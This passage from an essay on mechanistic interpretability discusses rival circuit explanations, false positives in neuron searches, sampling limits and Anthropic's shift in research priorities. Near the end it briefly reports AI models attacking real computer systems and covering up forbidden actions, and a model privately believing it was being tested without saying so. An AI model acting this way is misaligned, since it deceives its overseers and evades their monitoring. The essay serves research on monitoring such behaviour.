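The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them to one either.

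These numbers probably exaggerate how much is in doubt. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a redundant network may compute "x or y" in two places, and then both explanations are correct. They also require each neuron's activation to be read as yes or no. A neuron that adds two yes-or-no inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it computes "or", and between 1 and 2 it computes "and". Later neurons may rule out one of these readings, but the best description is that the neuron counts, which the search didn't allow.

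Some evidence also suggests that the problem could shrink in a model that does many things. As networks were trained to compute more logical functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell, up to about four functions, after which there was no clear change. Language models do far more than that, but they are also far larger, and nobody can search one exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which was bigger than the logic networks. They think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why, which seems right.

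### Structure in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this alongside a more familiar problem, finding things that aren't there. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests, and some came out positive by chance.

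Anyone searching for neurons runs the same risk. At the common threshold of p < 0.05, a search through the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B should turn up about 23,000 that seem to track a property, even if none of them does. A standard correction for this many tests would require a p-value below about one in nine million.

Such a correction is enough for the simplest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where some activity in a BERT with random weights seemed to track whether film reviews were favourable. It doesn't rule out effects that are well above chance but not much larger than a random network would produce. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, and "dreadful" is more common in unfavourable reviews, so a classifier trained on the network's activations can do better than guessing. As with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks,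 the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

A researcher can easily check for this by running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and seeing whether the real one gives a better match. If it gives a better match than all of 20 random versions, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. But this only shows that training made a difference, and all 159 mappings in the XOR network could pass the test and still contradict each other.

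For that problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation, and then calculate

error of an explanation = average difference between its answers and the network's answers

If one explanation has a lower error than all the others, the questions were enough to identify it. If several tie, the researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to return. Asking more questions can break the tie, and the most useful questions are those on which the rival explanations disagree. For example, the "Bible" and "number format" explanations of the 9.11 error predict different results for software versions.

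### Texts that nobody sampled

Specificity and sensitivity depend on the sample used to measure them, and the clock neuron shows how badly a sample can mislead. Suppose a researcher tried only four pairs of numbers: 0 and 0, 6 and 6, 3 and 3, and 0 and 6. The neuron is active on the first two, whose answer is 0, and silent on the others, whose answer is 6. The label "the answer is 0" would have perfect specificity and sensitivity on this sample, but it fails on 3 and 9, which also add up to 0. Knowing the procedure would have let the researcher predict this failure, which the label alone gives no reason to suspect.

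A larger sample helps only with texts of the same kind. If a label has no exceptions in 10,000 randomly chosen web pages, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such pages. But it could fail any proportion of the time on prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same unit in BERT seemed to mean different things in different collections of text.

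This is why testingthewaters wants to know which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on. One test the post proposes uses made-up patterns, so it would be hard to pass by recognising familiar text. A researcher invents a random process with hidden states, shows the model a list of observations from it, and asks for the next one. Because the pattern is new, a neuron label derived from web pages could help only if it described something the neuron does in general.

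In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a result that didn't carry over. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to be involved in a specific task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for the model's performance less well.

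Every scientific generalisation, in AI or elsewhere, depends on a sample and goes beyond it. But unlike most labels, a procedure such as rotation round a circle implies something definite about cases that nobody has tried.

### Do parts and steps make an explanation?

Many philosophers of science would say that this argument draws too sharp a line between parts and theories. They think explaining something often just means describing its mechanism, which includes its parts, what each one does and how their organisation produces the result. A biologist explains how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers and valves, and doesn't need an equation for hearts. On this view, a sound match between a neuron and its function is already part of an explanation. But the explanation also has to include the organisation. A list of valves that accurately noted when each one opens wouldn't explain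 why blood flows in one direction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view. They think that a network that has learned to handle new cases has acquired structure from its training data, and that this structure is itself an explanation of what the network does, even before anyone extracts it. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This is a stricter test than matching the network's outputs. For example, we could describe the clock network as adding two numbers and subtracting 12 if the total is 12 or more. That description would predict every answer correctly, but no step in the network corresponds to the subtraction.

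They also argue that each network has only one underlying explanation. This doesn't strictly contradict the results from the XOR networks, because a network could have a single complete description and still have many simplified ones that pass the available tests. However, researchers only ever have simplified descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that someone who believes in a true algorithm still needs evidence that identifies it.

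There is also no guarantee that people could understand such a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless they can. They call this assumption the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and describe it as a conjecture. The clock network supports the conjecture for one kind of arithmetic.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define precisely when a network carries out an algorithm. It requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The XOR experiments used a test inspired by this theory. Méloux and colleagues think the full theory could do better, because it also requires an account of every part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

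A sound match may need further restrictions before it amounts to a theory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that even a random network will appear to carry out a chosen algorithm if the translation between the two can be complicated enough. The match then depends mostly on the translation and very little on the network.

Scientists also choose between theories by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria based on such virtues for interpretability. These criteria seem useful mainly for rejecting bad explanations. A theory of a neuron that needs a new clause for each exception is probably wrong. But two explanations can be equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an explanation because it uses one more neuron than its rival.

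Another possible reply is that we don't need a single explanation. Physicists are untroubled by having two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which seem to describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If every explanation of a model correctly predicts what it will do and how to change it, then choosing between them may not matter in practice. This reply works only if the explanations also make the same predictions about new cases. The two XOR algorithms give the same output for every input, but they can lead to different predictions about what happens when part of the network fails or when further training changes it. Safety researchers want to predict both.

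### Cataloguing before theory

A catalogue of neurons could be the way to get a theory, even if it isn't one itself. Cammarata recommends looking at a network's neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and using AI agents to run experiments on a huge scale. He calls this "rapid normal science", borrowing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science" for the routine work that scientists do once they agree on the basics.

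Interpretability may not have reached that stage. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is, and that the confusion really comes from questions that look like technical details, such as where one circuit ends and another begins. The microprocessor study also gives reason for caution, because Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and a perfect record of every transistor's activity, and their methods still didn't lead them to the procedure.

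A good description of the parts can still suggest what to look for, as the clock network shows. In Llama, researchers who had found the neurons for Texas and for state capitals could test whether the model goes through the first to reach the second. The idea of a clock came from patterns in the trained network, while the steps to look for in Llama came from earlier work on another model. In both cases, researchers tested a specific guess about the procedure, which the microprocessor experiments didn't do. Researchers still need such a guess, though a catalogue of the parts can suggest one and help them check it.

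Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a mistake to start from individual neurons. They compare AI models to the weather and to human minds, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the important patterns appear only at a larger scale. Meteorologists don't track molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up what neurons contribute. They also argue that a model with terabytes of weights can't be summarised in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If it could be, they say, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

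The point about unusual cases is serious and applies to every summary label in this field. The point about size is weaker. A theory of how a model recalls capitals doesn't have to list the capitals, just as the rules of chess don't list the games. And a one-line program could in fact replace the clock network, although that conclusion has been presented as implausible.

They recommend representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across the whole network instead of neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge, and it may well be the better choice for controlling models. But a pattern that represents honesty is still a match between something inside the model and something it does, so the same questions about procedure, rival explanations and untested texts apply. The comparison with the weather doesn't clearly favour starting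 with the whole network either, because modern forecasts come from equations for how small parcels of air behave, combined over the whole atmosphere.

They judged the returns "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, before OpenAI traced emergent misalignment to a persona feature and before the recent work on neurons. Those results are useful returns, though they fall well short of fully explaining any large model.

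### Anthropic's change of priorities

The leading laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about full explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new work describing what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

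The change is partly due to difficulty, since Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get. But most of the reasons concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Someone investigating an incident like this needs to find out why one model did what it did, and can't wait for a general theory.

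Some tools for this avoid the question of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in ordinary language and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They rewarded both copies according to how closely the rebuilt vector matched the original. When they used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. They then checked these findings using other methods.

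That check matters because the training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. Lindsey considers such tools good enough to help monitor models in use but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Such tools also do not answer Marr's question about the grandmother cell. A description such as "the model thinks this is a test" may be accurate, but an investigator would still have to find out how the model reached that conclusion and whether it would have behaved differently without it.
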